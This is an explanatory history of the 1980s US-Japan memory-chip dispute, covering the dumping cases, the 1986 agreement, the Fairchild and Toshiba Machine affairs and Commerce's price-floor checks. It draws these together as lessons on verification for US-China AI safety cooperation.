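# What the US–Japan chip rivalry of the 1980s teaches about AI safety cooperation between rivals

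## What was the 1980s chip rivalry, and why compare it with AI?

The US–Japan chip rivalry was a dispute over trade and technology between American and Japanese makers of semiconductors, the silicon chips that store and process data in products from telephones to aircraft. It began in the late 1970s, when Japanese companies entered a market that American companies had built, and was most bitter between 1985 and 1987. The two governments signed an agreement on semiconductor trade on 2 September 1986 (the 1986 agreement), renegotiated it in 1991 and reached another settlement in 1996.

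Many of the executives and politicians involved, above all in the United States, treated chips as a matter of national strength. This outlook is usually called techno-nationalism, the view that a country's security and standing depend on its own firms leading in key technologies, so that a rival's gain is a loss. The dispute still produced agreements under which each side had to trust the other's figures or find a way to check them. Whether techno-nationalism crowded out cooperation between the two countries or helped bring some of it about depends a good deal on what they were fighting over, which was mostly memory chips.

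### Why memory chips sold on price

The central product was dynamic random-access memory, or DRAM, the standard chip in which a computer holds the data it is working on. The US International Trade Commission (USITC) explains how it works in *64K Dynamic Random Access Memory Components from Japan* (1986). The chip contains thousands of cells, each with a tiny transistor and a capacitor whose charge stands for a 0 or a 1. The cells lie in a grid, and "random access" means that the computer can go straight to any of them by row and column. The memory is "dynamic" because the charge leaks away and the chip has to keep restoring it. The other product in the dispute was the EPROM, or erasable programmable read-only memory, which keeps its contents with the power off. Ultraviolet light through a window in the case erases an EPROM so that the user can store a new program on it, according to USITC's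 *Erasable Programmable Read Only Memories from Japan* (1985).

The Commission found DRAMs from Japan and Idaho "essentially interchangeable" because they came in the same kind of package, with the same pin spacing, and fitted the same circuit boards. Buyers therefore compared prices. A new generation arrived every three or four years with four times the capacity of the last, from 1K (1,024 bits) in 1970 to 64K around 1980 and 256K in 1982. Customers switched once the new chip cost no more than about five times as much as the old one, and a company that missed the change could lose its sales within months.

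The costs of making chips made price wars likely. *Trade Politics and the Semiconductor Industry*, by the economist Douglas Irwin (1996), describes how chipmakers spent heavily on research and plant before their first sale, then made each extra chip at very low cost. Companies also learned to make chips more cheaply as they produced more. In a slump, each company did best to keep its lines running and cut its price, and when they all did so, prices collapsed. This had happened in 1974–75, before Japanese companies were serious competitors.

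In 1978 American companies held 70 percent of the world DRAM market and Japanese companies under 30 percent. By 1986 the American share was 20 percent and the Japanese share about 75. The change was slower across all semiconductors. American companies had more than 60 percent of that market at the end of the 1970s and Japanese companies less than 30, but by mid-1985 each side had about 45 percent. DRAMs made up only 7 percent of American chip purchases in 1985, and EPROMs another 3 percent, but Congress's auditors at GAO described certain mass-produced chips as "technology drivers", on which the industry depended for its ability to make a full range of products competitively. Some experts thought that losing these chips could put all of American microelectronics at risk, and vital national interests with it.

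Americans disagreed about why Japan had gained so much ground. In a 1983 report, the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), the American chipmakers' lobby, blamed the Japanese government. The SIA alleged that the government had provided between $507 million and $2 billion of support from 1976 to 1982, backed a research cartel and protected the home market. It called on Washington to defend "U.S. technological and economic leadership in this critical industrial sector". Irwin thinks the government's part was modest. He puts the main joint research programme at $200 million over four years and gives more weight to investment. Japanese firms spent about 28 percent of their sales on new capacity and equipment between 1978 and 1985, compared with 16 percent for American firms, and their ties to large banks let them keep spending through recessions. Quality mattered too. In 1981 a Hewlett-Packard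 representative told an industry conference that Japanese 16K chips had far fewer defects than American ones. Irwin worked in 1986–87 for the Council of Economic Advisers, a White House office that doubted the industry's case, but the investment figures and the defects do not depend on his politics. They make it hard to attribute the whole shift to the Japanese state.

### The companies and the officials

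Executives of five chipmakers, including Intel, Motorola and Advanced Micro Devices (AMD), founded the SIA in 1977. These were "merchant" firms, which sold their chips to others and wanted high prices. In 1982 the SIA gained political weight by admitting "captive" producers such as IBM and AT&T, which made chips mainly for their own machines. IBM was the world's largest chip producer but also a very large buyer, so it did not want prices to rise. After that, SIA members could agree that Japan should buy more American chips, but not that the SIA should seek duties on Japanese ones. Computer makers and other buyers belonged to a larger and looser body, the American Electronics Association.

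Japan's big chip producers, such as NEC, Hitachi, Toshiba and Fujitsu, were also big users of chips. The Electronic Industries Association of Japan (EIAJ) represented them. The Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) guided them, though it had no legal power to make them cut their output. MITI's main counterpart in Washington was the US Trade Representative (USTR), the cabinet-level official who negotiates trade agreements. The Commerce Department, which administers the law on unfairly cheap imports, was the US chip industry's strongest supporter in the government.

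An earlier slump, in 1981–82, had already brought the chipmakers to Washington. They found little sympathy there. William Brock, then the USTR, advised the SIA against a formal complaint and set up a working group with Japan instead. In November 1982 the group agreed to lower tariffs and to collect data on Japanese chip shipments. The data did not include prices, because the Justice Department thought that collecting them might break the antitrust law against price fixing. There were grounds for this concern. When the Commerce Department warned MITI in 1982 that it might start watching chip prices, MITI passed the warning on and Japanese firms exported less. Within months the Justice Department was investigating whether those firms had colluded to raise prices in the United States. A second round of talks in 1983 recommended ending chip tariffs, and both countries did so on 1 March 1985.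 The first data-sharing arrangement came out of the earlier slump, when the industry and Congress were pressing the administration to act. That pressure eased only from mid-1983, when demand surged and the executives were busy filling orders.

### The slump of 1985 and the four cases

US microcomputer sales grew fivefold between 1981 and 1984, then fell by 8 percent in 1985. The DRAM market shrank by about 60 percent. The price of a 64K chip fell from about $3.00 in early 1984 to $0.75 by the middle of 1985, and the price of a 256K chip fell from $31 to $3. The merchant firms went from a pre-tax profit of over 14 percent of sales to a loss of almost 10 percent.

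Most American companies that sold DRAMs stopped making them. AMD ended production in May 1985, and Intel announced its withdrawal in October. That same month, the parent company of Mostek, a Texas producer, shut it down; it later sold Mostek's assets. Motorola and National Semiconductor also left. Only Texas Instruments and Micron Technology, a small company in Boise, Idaho, still made DRAMs for sale, while IBM and AT&T continued to make them for their own use.

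Japan's share of the blame is less clear than the departures suggest. A government working group cited by Irwin calculated that weaker demand caused three-quarters of the fall in American chip revenues, and lost market share only a quarter. Japan's share of American chip purchases was falling at the time, and Japanese firms also had losses and layoffs. But import figures understate the pressure from Japan. DRAMs traded in a single world market, so extra Japanese output lowered prices for American firms even when the chips were sold elsewhere.

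American trade law offered the companies two main routes. One was the law against dumping, which means selling abroad below the home price or below the cost of production. The Commerce Department decides whether dumping has taken place and by what margin, and the USITC decides whether it has injured an American industry. If both say yes, importers pay a duty equal to the margin. The procedure took about 280 days. The other route was Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which lets the United States retaliate against "unreasonable" foreign trade practices. In 1984, with the SIA's encouragement, Congress had broadened the definition of "unreasonable" to cover anything that denied American firms "fair and equitable market opportunities". The USTR has 45 days to accept or reject a petition. If he accepts it, he must try to negotiate a remedy, and the United States can impose sanctions if negotiations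 fail.

Both routes were in use within six months. Irwin gives the margins below, which Commerce had announced by the spring of 1986.

| Date | Who brought the case | Complaint | Dumping margins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 June 1985 | SIA | Section 301: barriers to foreign chips in Japan | None (not a dumping case) |
| 24 June 1985 | Micron | Dumping of 64K DRAMs | 11.87 to 35.34 percent (final) |
| 30 September 1985 | Intel, AMD and National Semiconductor | Dumping of EPROMs | 21.7 to 188.0 percent (preliminary) |
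| 6 December 1985 | Commerce Department | Dumping of DRAMs of 256K and above | 19.8 to 108.72 percent (preliminary) |

The SIA's petition rested on a comparison of market shares. In 1984 American firms made 83 percent of chip sales at home, 55 percent in Europe and 47 percent in other markets, but only 11 percent in Japan. Their share in Japan had hardly changed since 1975, when the country abolished most of its formal barriers. The EIAJ replied that the petition identified no current government practice that kept foreign chips out. Economists in the Reagan administration made the same objection and added that Japanese firms did no better in the American market than American firms did in Japan. The petition went forward anyway. It asked to open a foreign market rather than to close the American one, which suited a White House under attack in Congress over the trade deficit. The American Electronics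 Association also supported it, because its members didn't see how they could lose by it.

Micron was not an SIA member at the time and did not need its consent. After Micron filed, three SIA members filed the EPROM case. The Commerce Department's own case was the most unusual of the four, because the government had never before started such a case over chips without a company's petition. Clyde Prestowitz, a department official, proposed it as "shock treatment" to gain leverage in negotiation. The case covered future generations of chips as well as existing ones, but two of the commissioners, in USITC's *Dynamic Random Access Memory Semiconductors of 256 Kilobits and Above from Japan* (1986), limited their preliminary finding to chips of up to one megabit.

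All three dumping cases depended on what it cost a Japanese company to make a chip, which the Americans did not know. For that reason, the SIA's 1983 report had not alleged dumping. The petitioners now argued that prices in Japan were themselves below cost, and they asked Commerce to use a "constructed value", a fair price calculated from production costs plus a set profit. Because that price included a profit, a finding of dumping did not prove that anyone was selling at a loss. The one Japanese firm with verifiable profit figures for 64K DRAMs in early 1985 had earned more than the 8 percent that the law takes as a minimum. The Federal Trade Commission (1986), an American competition agency, told the USITC that predatory pricing, meaning low prices designed to drive rivals out, was unlikely in the DRAM market. The USITC nonetheless found injury in Micron's case by four votes to two, citing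 the industry's poor finances and the effect of imports on prices.

### The settlement of 1986

Almost nobody wanted the duties themselves, for reasons given in *The U.S.-Japan Semiconductor Trade Conflict* (Irwin, 1996). IBM and the computer makers feared that the United States would become a "high-priced island" for chips. The merchant firms expected Japanese producers to dump chips in other countries instead and take the merchant firms' customers there. The Japanese producers preferred to limit their own exports and keep the benefit of the higher prices. Only Micron had much to gain from letting the cases continue.

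Serious negotiations between MITI and the USTR began early in 1986. Only officials could take part, but SIA representatives often sat in the next room and advised the American side on what the SIA would accept. The SIA wanted an end to dumping everywhere, not just in the United States, and a definite share of the Japanese market. MITI and the EIAJ wanted the cases closed without promising anything specific on either point. The Japanese position weakened month by month. Commerce announced large preliminary dumping margins in March, and in May the House of Representatives voted 408 to 5 to recommend retaliation if the talks failed. The Los Angeles Times' *The U.S. and Japan reached a chip agreement* (1986) reported that the USTR, Clayton Yeutter, met the MITI minister, Michio Watanabe, for almost 14 hours in late May and came away with a basic accord. In June an American negotiator told the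 Japanese that the cabinet was ready to impose sanctions, which was apparently a bluff.

The negotiators finished shortly before midnight on 30 July, a day before the deadline. Reagan (1986), in *Determination Under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974*, accepted the result the next day and suspended the SIA's case on condition that Japan kept its commitments. The two governments formally signed the agreement on 2 September. A panel under GATT, the treaty that then governed world trade, later recorded that dumping proceedings on certain kinds of chip were suspended at the same time. Under the agreement, MITI would collect exporters' costs and prices to prevent dumping, and a secret side letter recorded the American industry's "expectation" of a 20 percent share of the Japanese market. Irwin judged that Japan had largely capitulated.

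### The comparison with AI, and how to test it

The chip rivalry is comparable with AI because many people in Washington and Beijing see leadership in AI much as the SIA saw leadership in chips. But the two countries also share some dangers, and in September 2026 they agreed on a channel for notifying each other of serious AI incidents. Such a channel raises questions that the chip negotiators also faced: what each side must report, who checks it, and what happens if one side thinks the other is cheating. The largest difference is that Japan was an American ally. In the Institute of Geoeconomics' *Looking back 20 years to learn lessons from the U.S.-Japan chip war*, which compares that dispute with the present one over Chinese chips, Paul Nadeau points out that Japan had a security treaty with the United States and no ambition to challenge it militarily, which limited American fears. In 1985,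 for example, the State Department and the National Security Council were reluctant to call a friend an unfair trader, and a faction in the Pentagon wanted to keep buying inexpensive Japanese components. It is hard to imagine the Pentagon defending Chinese suppliers for their low prices.

Three kinds of cooperation matter for the comparison, and techno-nationalism could have affected each differently. Joint standards are technical specifications or rules that both sides follow. Techno-nationalism would have crowded them out if companies or governments abandoned or avoided a common specification because a rival stood to gain from it. American and Japanese DRAMs already fitted the same circuit boards before the 1986 agreement, so that compatibility can't be credited to the dispute. A later standard could be, if its founders gave the dispute as their reason for meeting.

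Information sharing means giving the other side data that one would otherwise keep. The best evidence that rivalry crowded out sharing would be a refusal made for national advantage, such as a company ending technology exchanges with a foreign partner or a research programme excluding foreigners. The missing price data of 1982 do not qualify, because the obstacle was antitrust law. Evidence that rivalry helped sharing would be data that changed hands only because the dispute had created a demand for them.

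Verification means checking, by agreed methods, whether the other side is keeping its promises. The 1982 and 1983 accords had no system for checking prices or costs, so techno-nationalism had little verification to undo. It could still have prevented checks from developing if a government had refused them on national security grounds, or had ignored the agreed procedure and punished its rival based on its own evidence. Techno-nationalism would have helped verification if political pressure over chips led the two sides to accept checks they had earlier avoided.

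In all three cases, the order of events alone does little to show that the rivalry led to cooperation. The strong dollar, the trade deficit and swings in the chip market also influenced events, and some cooperation would have happened without any dispute. The reasons participants gave at the time are better evidence, where records of them survive. Japan signed the 1986 agreement under threat of duties and sanctions, so any checks that followed resulted partly from the rivalry, but through American pressure. That makes them weaker support for cooperation between the United States and China than a case in which American and Japanese companies each had something to gain.

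## How did treating chips as a national security matter change policy?

The trade cases of 1985 were about prices and market shares, and the chipmakers won the 1986 agreement without much help from the armed forces. In the months after the signing, the argument that a country unable to make its own memory chips might not be able to win a war became more influential in Washington. Two disputes in 1987 tested how much this argument could change policy, one over a Japanese company's attempt to buy an American chipmaker and the other over a Japanese company's sale of forbidden machine tools to the Soviet Union.

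### Techno-nationalists and their critics

A task force of the Defense Science Board (1987), which advises the Pentagon, made the argument most fully. Its chairman was Norman Augustine, the president of the defence contractor Martin Marietta. The task force reasoned that American forces relied on better technology to beat larger armies, that electronics contributed most to this advantage, and that semiconductors were the key to electronics. To lead in semiconductors, a country had to produce them competitively in high volume, which depended on the commercial market. American companies were losing that market, so the task force concluded that the leading technology would soon be abroad and the armed forces would have to buy it there.

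Much of this was a forecast. The Board's chairman described dependence on foreign chips as "modest today", and the task force found it hard to say how many were in weapons already in service. The claim about high-volume production was the doubtful one. The task force held that DRAMs drove progress in all chip technology, and that the American merchant firms' share of DRAMs had fallen from nearly 100 percent to less than 5. (It gave that figure for all DRAMs in one place and for only the newest generation in another.) It also found that American companies still led in microprocessors and custom logic chips, though Japan was catching up. The argument failed if American companies could keep that lead without making DRAMs, and later events suggest that they could. Most of the companies that had left the DRAM business never went back, and Paul Nadeau of the Institute of Geoeconomics credits the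 American recovery to innovation and the collapse of Japan's bubble economy, not to the trade agreements.

The task force did not put most of the blame on Japan, an explanation Augustine called "a gross oversimplification". Like Irwin, the task force pointed to investment, though its figures were higher. It reported that Japanese companies had spent about 35 percent of their sales on plant and equipment, compared with 20 percent for American merchant firms. Lawrence J. Arena, in a paper for a State Department seminar in March 1987, also thought weak manufacturing was a bigger problem than unfair trade.

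The task force's main remedy was a manufacturing institute, to which the Pentagon would give about $200 million a year for five years. It closely resembled SEMATECH, the consortium chipmakers were already planning. The task force admired how Japanese companies shared basic research and then competed fiercely over products, and it wanted American companies to do the same. Only American-owned companies could join. Brian McCarten, in *Breaking the Grip of High-Tech Imports*, accepted that the dependence was risky but thought the Pentagon was the wrong body to rescue a commercial industry.

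Clyde Prestowitz, who had proposed the Commerce Department's own dumping case, extended the argument beyond weapons in *Trading Places* (1988). He argued that Japan treated the strength of its main industries as a matter of national security, and that American officials left industry to the market and put the military alliance ahead of trade disputes.

The best-known Japanese text was *The Japan That Can Say No* (1989), by the politician Shintaro Ishihara and Akio Morita, the chairman of Sony. Morita mostly criticized American managers for being short-sighted. Ishihara argued that American missiles needed Japanese chips for their accuracy, and that Japan could upset the military balance by selling its chips to the Soviet Union instead. His claim and the Defense Science Board's fear both rested on the premise that countries that make chips have power over countries that need them. An unofficial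 translation soon circulated in Washington, where it probably added to that fear.

Robert Reich, a political economist at Harvard, attacked this way of thinking in "The Rise of Techno-Nationalism", an article in *The Atlantic* in May 1987. He thought Americans were guarding their inventions when their real weakness was turning them into products, which working with foreigners might fix but keeping them out would not. In "Biting Hands That Feed Us", a book excerpt in the *Los Angeles Times*, he later gave the example of Arco Solar. Its American owner had spent 12 years and $200 million on solar cells, did not want to invest more, and sold the company to Siemens of West Germany. Reich thought foreign money could leave Americans better off in such cases. A reply in *The American Prospect* objected that a nation's prosperity still depended heavily on companies based there, and that many foreign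 governments regulated their markets to America's disadvantage.

*Techno-Nationalism and Techno-Globalism* (1995), by the economists Sylvia Ostry and Richard Nelson, compares the two outlooks. Companies were spreading their research, production and alliances across borders while governments were trying to keep the benefits of technology at home. Much of the friction between rich countries came from the conflict between these efforts. Fairchild's managers, for example, wanted a Japanese owner, but part of the American government opposed it.

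### Fujitsu's bid for Fairchild

Much of Silicon Valley grew out of Fairchild Semiconductor, where Robert Noyce developed the first practical integrated circuit before leaving to help found Intel. By 1986 Fairchild was losing money, and Schlumberger, the French-controlled oil-services company that had bought it in 1979, was growing impatient. Fairchild's chief executive, Donald Brooks, feared that Schlumberger would break up the company or close it, so he approached Fujitsu. On 23 October 1986 Fujitsu announced that it would buy 80 percent of Fairchild for an estimated $200 million.

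The government had almost no legal means of stopping the sale, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Fairchild Deal* (1987). Pentagon lawyers looked for one and found nothing that applied. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a panel of officials from several departments, could review a foreign purchase but not forbid it, and in about ten years it had never opposed one. The Justice Department could block a sale on antitrust grounds, but even a leading opponent of the sale doubted that it raised an antitrust problem.

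| Who objected | Grounds | What weighed against them |
|---|---|---|
| Malcolm Baldrige, Commerce Secretary | Companies that had dumped chips should not profit by buying a weakened victim; Fujitsu might use Fairchild to sell supercomputers in America | Fairchild's sales network handled $15 chips, not $15 million computers |
| Michael Smith, deputy US Trade Representative | Economic strength is part of national security; Japan should open its markets before it could invest freely | President Reagan's policy of welcoming foreign investment |
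| Stephen Bryen, deputy under secretary of defense | America could lose its chip industry; Japan had let sensitive technology reach the Soviet Union | Fairchild did no classified work and was no defence contractor's only source of technology |
| National Security Agency, according to Bryen | Cray, which made its supercomputers, bought vital chips from both Fairchild and Fujitsu; Fujitsu, a rival of Cray, could withhold them | Cray already depended partly on Fujitsu |

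The Treasury, the State Department and the White House economists supported the sale or at least opposed intervention. The Pentagon was divided. Richard Armitage, an assistant secretary of defense, argued that Fujitsu would bring Fairchild new technology that American forces could use. One official called the security issue "a red herring". On 19 February 1987 the senior members of CFIUS met again and could not agree.

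By then the opponents had also delayed the sale by raising so many questions in the antitrust review that, in mid-December, the Justice Department asked the companies for data that would take months to assemble. A department official denied that the request was meant to cause delay, but one opponent admitted, "We did everything we could within the law to delay that process." In March Baldrige attacked the sale in public and took it to the cabinet. Schlumberger and Fujitsu abandoned the deal on 16 March, before any agency had reached a decision. A Schlumberger spokesman told the Los Angeles Times, "These were political reasons" (*Deal to Sell Fairchild Semiconductor to Fujitsu Canceled*, 1987).

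Schlumberger's own purchase of Fairchild in 1979 had met no comparable opposition, so foreign ownership alone cannot have been the objection to Fujitsu. Schlumberger had satisfied the Pentagon by running Fairchild through a subsidiary in New York, and Fujitsu could have offered to do the same. The one good reason to treat the two buyers differently was that Fujitsu competed with both Fairchild and Cray, whereas Schlumberger was an oil-services company. The National Security Agency worried about Cray's chip supply because of this competition. That was the strongest objection, although a binding promise of supply might have answered it. Most of the other objections were complaints about Japanese trade or predictions of what further purchases would do to the American industry, and did not show that this sale would make any American weapon less reliable.

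National Semiconductor then bought Fairchild for $122 million, which many observers thought "a steal", Tech Monitor reported. In 1988 Congress created the legal power that Baldrige had lacked. The Exon-Florio amendment, discussed in Navarro, Ramirez and Ryan's *Fairchild and Fujitsu Confront National Security*, let the president block foreign takeovers that threatened national security. Purchases could still go ahead after a review. When the French company Matra wanted to buy three divisions of Fairchild Industries, a separate aerospace company, CFIUS extended its review so the Commerce Department could assess how Matra controlled exports of sensitive technology. The president then allowed the purchase, according to the *Statement by Press Secretary Fitzwater on the Proposed Foreign Acquisition*. Nobody had tried to settle the Fujitsu case by examining the buyer's controls.

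### The Toshiba Machine affair

The Defense Science Board's task force had worried about relying on foreign suppliers, but it had worried even more that moving chip production overseas might make it easier for the Soviet Union to get the technology. Six weeks after Fujitsu withdrew, an American newspaper revealed that a Japanese company had sold the Soviet navy's shipbuilders technology other than chips that they badly wanted.

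The sale broke the rules of CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, through which Japan and the Western allies agreed on what they would not sell to communist countries. *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident* (Wrubel, 1989) explains that CoCom, which began work in Paris in 1950, was not based on a treaty. Its members kept secret lists of nuclear items, weapons, and civilian goods with military uses, and any exception for a sensitive item needed unanimous consent. Each government enforced the lists on its own exporters, and CoCom could not punish a member that failed to do so. Members could also evade the rules by not seeking approval, as France did in the 1970s when it sold metal-forming presses to the Soviet Union. The United States generally overlooked such lapses because it feared that pressure would break CoCom up.

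In 1981 Toshiba Machine, just over half owned by the electronics company Toshiba, agreed to supply four large milling machines to a Soviet trade organisation. The machines could control movement along nine axes independently, so they could cut propeller blades in complicated shapes that made less noise under water, making submarines harder to track. Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned arms company, supplied the computers that guided the machines. The export papers described a simpler two-axis model, which CoCom's rules allowed, and named an electricity company in Leningrad as the customer. MITI approved the export without question. In Leningrad, Kongsberg's employees restored the machines to their full capability, according to The Christian Science Monitor. In 1984 Toshiba Machine sent four smaller propeller-milling machines for $10.7 million and called them drilling machines, according to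 *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Case* from King's College London.

CoCom's safeguards relied mainly on documents. An importer's government certified that goods would arrive and stay in the country, and the buyer declared what it would use them for. These documents could not expose an exporter and a buyer who were lying together. Inspectors could have compared the machine with the licence before it left Japan, but no Japanese official noticed that they differed. Soviet engineers also visited Japan four times, and Japanese and Norwegian engineers went to the Soviet Union six times to install the machines, but no one acted on these visits.

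Japanese and Pentagon officials gave different accounts of how the sale was discovered. Japanese officials said that in December 1985 the Moscow manager of Wako Koeki, the small trading company that had arranged the deal, demanded money for his silence and wrote to CoCom when he did not get it. Pentagon officials said they had pieced the story together from clues. Wrubel reports both accounts without choosing between them. In either case, routine checks had not caught the sale. A Detroit newspaper made it public at the end of April 1987.

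A Pentagon official estimated that the Soviet Union had gained seven to ten years in propeller development, and that the United States would have to spend $25 billion to $30 billion to compensate. Another estimate put the cost of adapting American detection equipment at more than $10 billion. The true figure may be much lower. The Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba Unit, 2 Executives Guilty in Export Case* reports that American officials later contradicted each other about whether Soviet propellers had become quieter before or after the sale. The deception itself is not in doubt, since a Japanese court convicted Toshiba Machine and two of its executives in March 1988.

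Wrubel recounts that ten congressmen took sledgehammers to Toshiba radios outside the Capitol. On 30 June 1987 the Senate voted down a permanent import ban by 78 to 19, then adopted Senator Jake Garn's proposal to ban imports from Toshiba and Kongsberg, including the parent companies, for two to five years. The Reagan administration objected that other countries might retaliate and that allies might become less willing to take part in CoCom. There was also no evidence that Toshiba, the parent company, had known of the sale. Congress included a narrower version in the trade act of August 1988, which for three years barred imports from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading arm and stopped the federal government from buying from their parent companies.

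Japan had acted well before then. Its government barred Toshiba Machine from trading with the Soviet bloc for a year from May 1987, the harshest administrative penalty available, and began to rewrite its export law that summer. The old law was weaker than Japan's allies may have realised. In 1969 the Tokyo District Court had ruled that MITI could restrict exports only for economic reasons, so a refusal based on CoCom's lists was illegal. MITI kept enforcing the lists, and exporters rarely challenged it. The Nomos Corporation, a Washington firm that studied Japan's controls about three years after the affair, recorded the changes.

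| | Before the affair | After the affair |
|---|---|---|
| Legal grounds for refusing an export | Economic reasons only | Also international peace and security |
| Longest prison sentence | 3 years | 5 years |
| Longest ban on exporting | 1 year | 3 years |
| Attempted violations | No penalty under the export law | Punishable |
| MITI staff for strategic exports | 40 | 103 |
| Public prosecutions | At most 3 in 35 years | Toshiba Machine and at least 5 others |

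MITI also demanded the original sales contract with each application, and nearly 2,200 companies set up internal programmes to check their own exports. MITI had approved nearly 700 of these programmes when the study appeared. Police began to open cases themselves. Previously, MITI had usually been the only agency to find violations, and it had the competing job of promoting Japanese industry. In 1987, a Japanese newspaper reported that a MITI official had written a memo explaining how Toshiba Machine could get round CoCom's rules.

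These reforms did more than punish a competitor. American and Japanese officials held three meetings on export controls after October 1987, and two MITI examiners went to the Commerce Department to learn how it screened applications. Japan, previously a silent member of CoCom, began making technical proposals there, one of which broke a deadlock between the United States and West Germany over machine tools. More prosecutions do not prove that fewer goods leaked, and each government still policed its own exporters. But Japan now had better laws, more inspectors and closer contact with American officials.

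American anger helped push Japan and Norway to strengthen their laws, but the sanctions themselves did not. According to official notes in a CIA file from September 1987, both countries had already strengthened their laws, eleven months before the trade act imposed the sanctions. The threat of losing the American market was enough, as it had been in 1986. Japan also had its own reason to comply, because its officials regarded the Soviet Union as a military threat in the Pacific and better controls served Japanese security too. The United States and China have no common enemy of that kind, which limits what we can learn from the affair about controls between them.

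### Was the security argument a cover for lobbying?

Chipmakers stood to gain from much of what the security argument recommended, and there are good reasons to suspect they used it as cover for their own interests. The industry was too small to command attention by size alone. According to Irwin, it had 184,000 American workers in 1989, compared with nearly 1.7 million in textiles and clothing. It helped that about a third of the industry's workers were in California, whose Republican and Democratic senators both championed it. The industry also benefited from the belief that chips were "strategic", a word Irwin treats as industry rhetoric.

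He explains the 1986 agreement mainly by the trade deficit and pressure from Congress, and relies very little on military arguments. The order of events fits this view. The Defense Science Board's task force finished its work only in December 1986, eighteen months after the SIA's petition and nearly four months after the agreement. According to the Heritage Foundation's *U.S.-Japan Trade War* (1987), Congress was still the main worry in April 1987, when officials defended new tariffs on Japanese goods as a way to prevent something worse.

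The suspicion is even stronger with Fairchild. The SIA promised Brooks that it would stay out of the matter, and officially it did. But Charles Sporck, the head of National Semiconductor, told reporters that the sale was bad for the American industry, and his company later bought Fairchild cheaply. Tech Monitor reported Brooks's complaint that competitors, above all Noyce and Wilfred Corrigan of LSI Logic, had kept the defence argument alive. Baldrige mixed security arguments with trade arguments. Reuters' *Baldrige Opposes Japanese Purchase of Firm* described his fear that the armed forces would depend on a foreign company for missile and intelligence equipment. In March he complained to reporters that Japan would not buy American supercomputers, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *US says it will get tough with Japan on trade*. Blocking the Fairchild sale made sense as a reprisal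 for that refusal, but the refusal had no bearing on military security.

Still, some people who made the security argument had no commercial stake in it. Bryen told his staff to stop the sale as soon as he heard of it. Charles Ferguson, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, called the Pentagon and the White House on the day the bid appeared in the newspapers. The Defense Science Board's task force sought public money for the chipmakers, but it also told them that their investment and quality had been poor, which an industry lobby would not usually do.

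The Toshiba affair is even harder to explain as lobbying by producers. Toshiba was one of Japan's big chipmakers, and a ban on its products would have removed a competitor from the American market. But several of the largest American companies lobbied against the ban because they relied on Toshiba as a supplier. Toshiba was Apple's only source, for example, for the printer in its desktop publishing system.

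## How were chip prices checked, and why did the checks end?

By 1987, Fujitsu and Toshiba, the companies at the centre of that year's two disputes, were reporting their production costs to the American government. Under the settlement of 1986, they and other Japanese chipmakers gave the Commerce Department a record of every sale of certain memory chips in the United States and agreed to let its officials verify the figures. In 1982 the Justice Department had stopped American negotiators from even asking for prices, but four years later Japanese companies facing dumping duties accepted much more intrusive checks. Most of the trouble started with their sales in the rest of the world, which were covered by a far vaguer promise.

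### Two systems of reporting

Under the stricter system, companies signed contracts with the Commerce Department, which in return suspended its dumping cases on EPROMs and on DRAMs of 256K and above. The Department of Commerce's *Erasable Programmable Read Only Memory Semiconductors From Japan; Suspension of Investigation* (1986) gives the terms for EPROMs. Each company promised not to sell to an unrelated American buyer below its own fair market value (legally termed "foreign market value"), a minimum price that Commerce calculated every quarter from the company's costs. Irwin describes similar quarterly minimum prices for DRAMs.

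For EPROMs, the companies sent Commerce a computer tape listing all their American sales a month after each quarter ended. Fujitsu, Hitachi and Toshiba, which Commerce had investigated in the original case, also sent their production costs and profits. Commerce calculated a price floor for each company and showed the company its calculations. The parties then had seven days to comment, in no more than ten pages. Commerce issued the final figure about ten days before the quarter in which it would apply. Officials could verify the cost and sales data twice a year, or more often if they saw a need. If they could not verify a figure, they could use the "best information available" instead, so a company with poor records risked having its floor based on someone else's data.

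Commerce could also show the companies' confidential data to representatives of the American firms that had brought the case, under an order restricting its use. The Japanese companies signed without admitting to any dumping.

The second system covered other chips sold in the United States, including some microprocessors and a faster type of memory. Its rules were in the 1986 agreement itself, which GATT circulated as *Arrangement between the Government of Japan and the Government of the United States* (1986). Each exporter sent MITI its costs and prices for each product, on a form the two governments had agreed on. MITI kept the data confidential, and the Americans had no right to see it. If they believed a Japanese company was selling below its fair value, they had to present their own evidence and could then demand consultations, which were limited to 14 days unless both sides agreed to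 extend them. Japan had to take "appropriate actions" under its laws to prevent such sales.

The United States also kept the right to open a new dumping case. If it did, Japan would encourage the companies to give Commerce, within 14 days of receiving a questionnaire, the data they had already sent to MITI. Commerce could therefore get the data MITI held during a dispute, but only if the companies agreed. For EPROMs and DRAMs, the Americans relied much less on Japanese goodwill because the figures went directly to the US government.

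### Why the price floors lagged

To set a floor, Commerce took a company's production cost, added overheads such as research and administration, and added a profit, which by law had to be at least 8 percent. Suppose a chip cost $2.00 to make between October and December and its share of overheads was $0.50. Adding 8 percent to the $2.50 total gave a floor of $2.70. The company reported these costs by 31 January, Commerce issued the floor by 20 March, and the floor applied from April to June. Chip costs usually fell as companies gained experience, so suppose the total cost fell by 10 percent a quarter.

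| Quarter | Stage | Total cost of a chip | Cost plus 8 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| October to December | The company incurs the costs that it will report | $2.50 | $2.70 |
| January to March | Commerce calculates the floor | $2.25 | $2.43 |
| April to June | The floor of $2.70 applies | $2.03 | $2.19 |

By the spring, a floor based on current costs would have been $2.19. The company had to charge at least $2.70, or 23 percent more, and made a profit of about a third of its costs instead of 8 percent. Commerce could count savings that a company expected, but only those expected in the quarter when it filed its report. In this example, that would have lowered the floor to $2.43, which was still 11 percent too high.

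The lag caused trouble with the first floors, which Commerce issued in August 1986, before the formal signing, using old production data. By late September the American price of a 256K DRAM had almost doubled. Irwin reports that members of the American Electronics Association were shocked, because they had thought the high dumping margins were a bargaining tool and never expected to pay prices based on them. Some warned that they might have to move production abroad. The SIA gave Commerce better data, and the next quarter's floors were lower.

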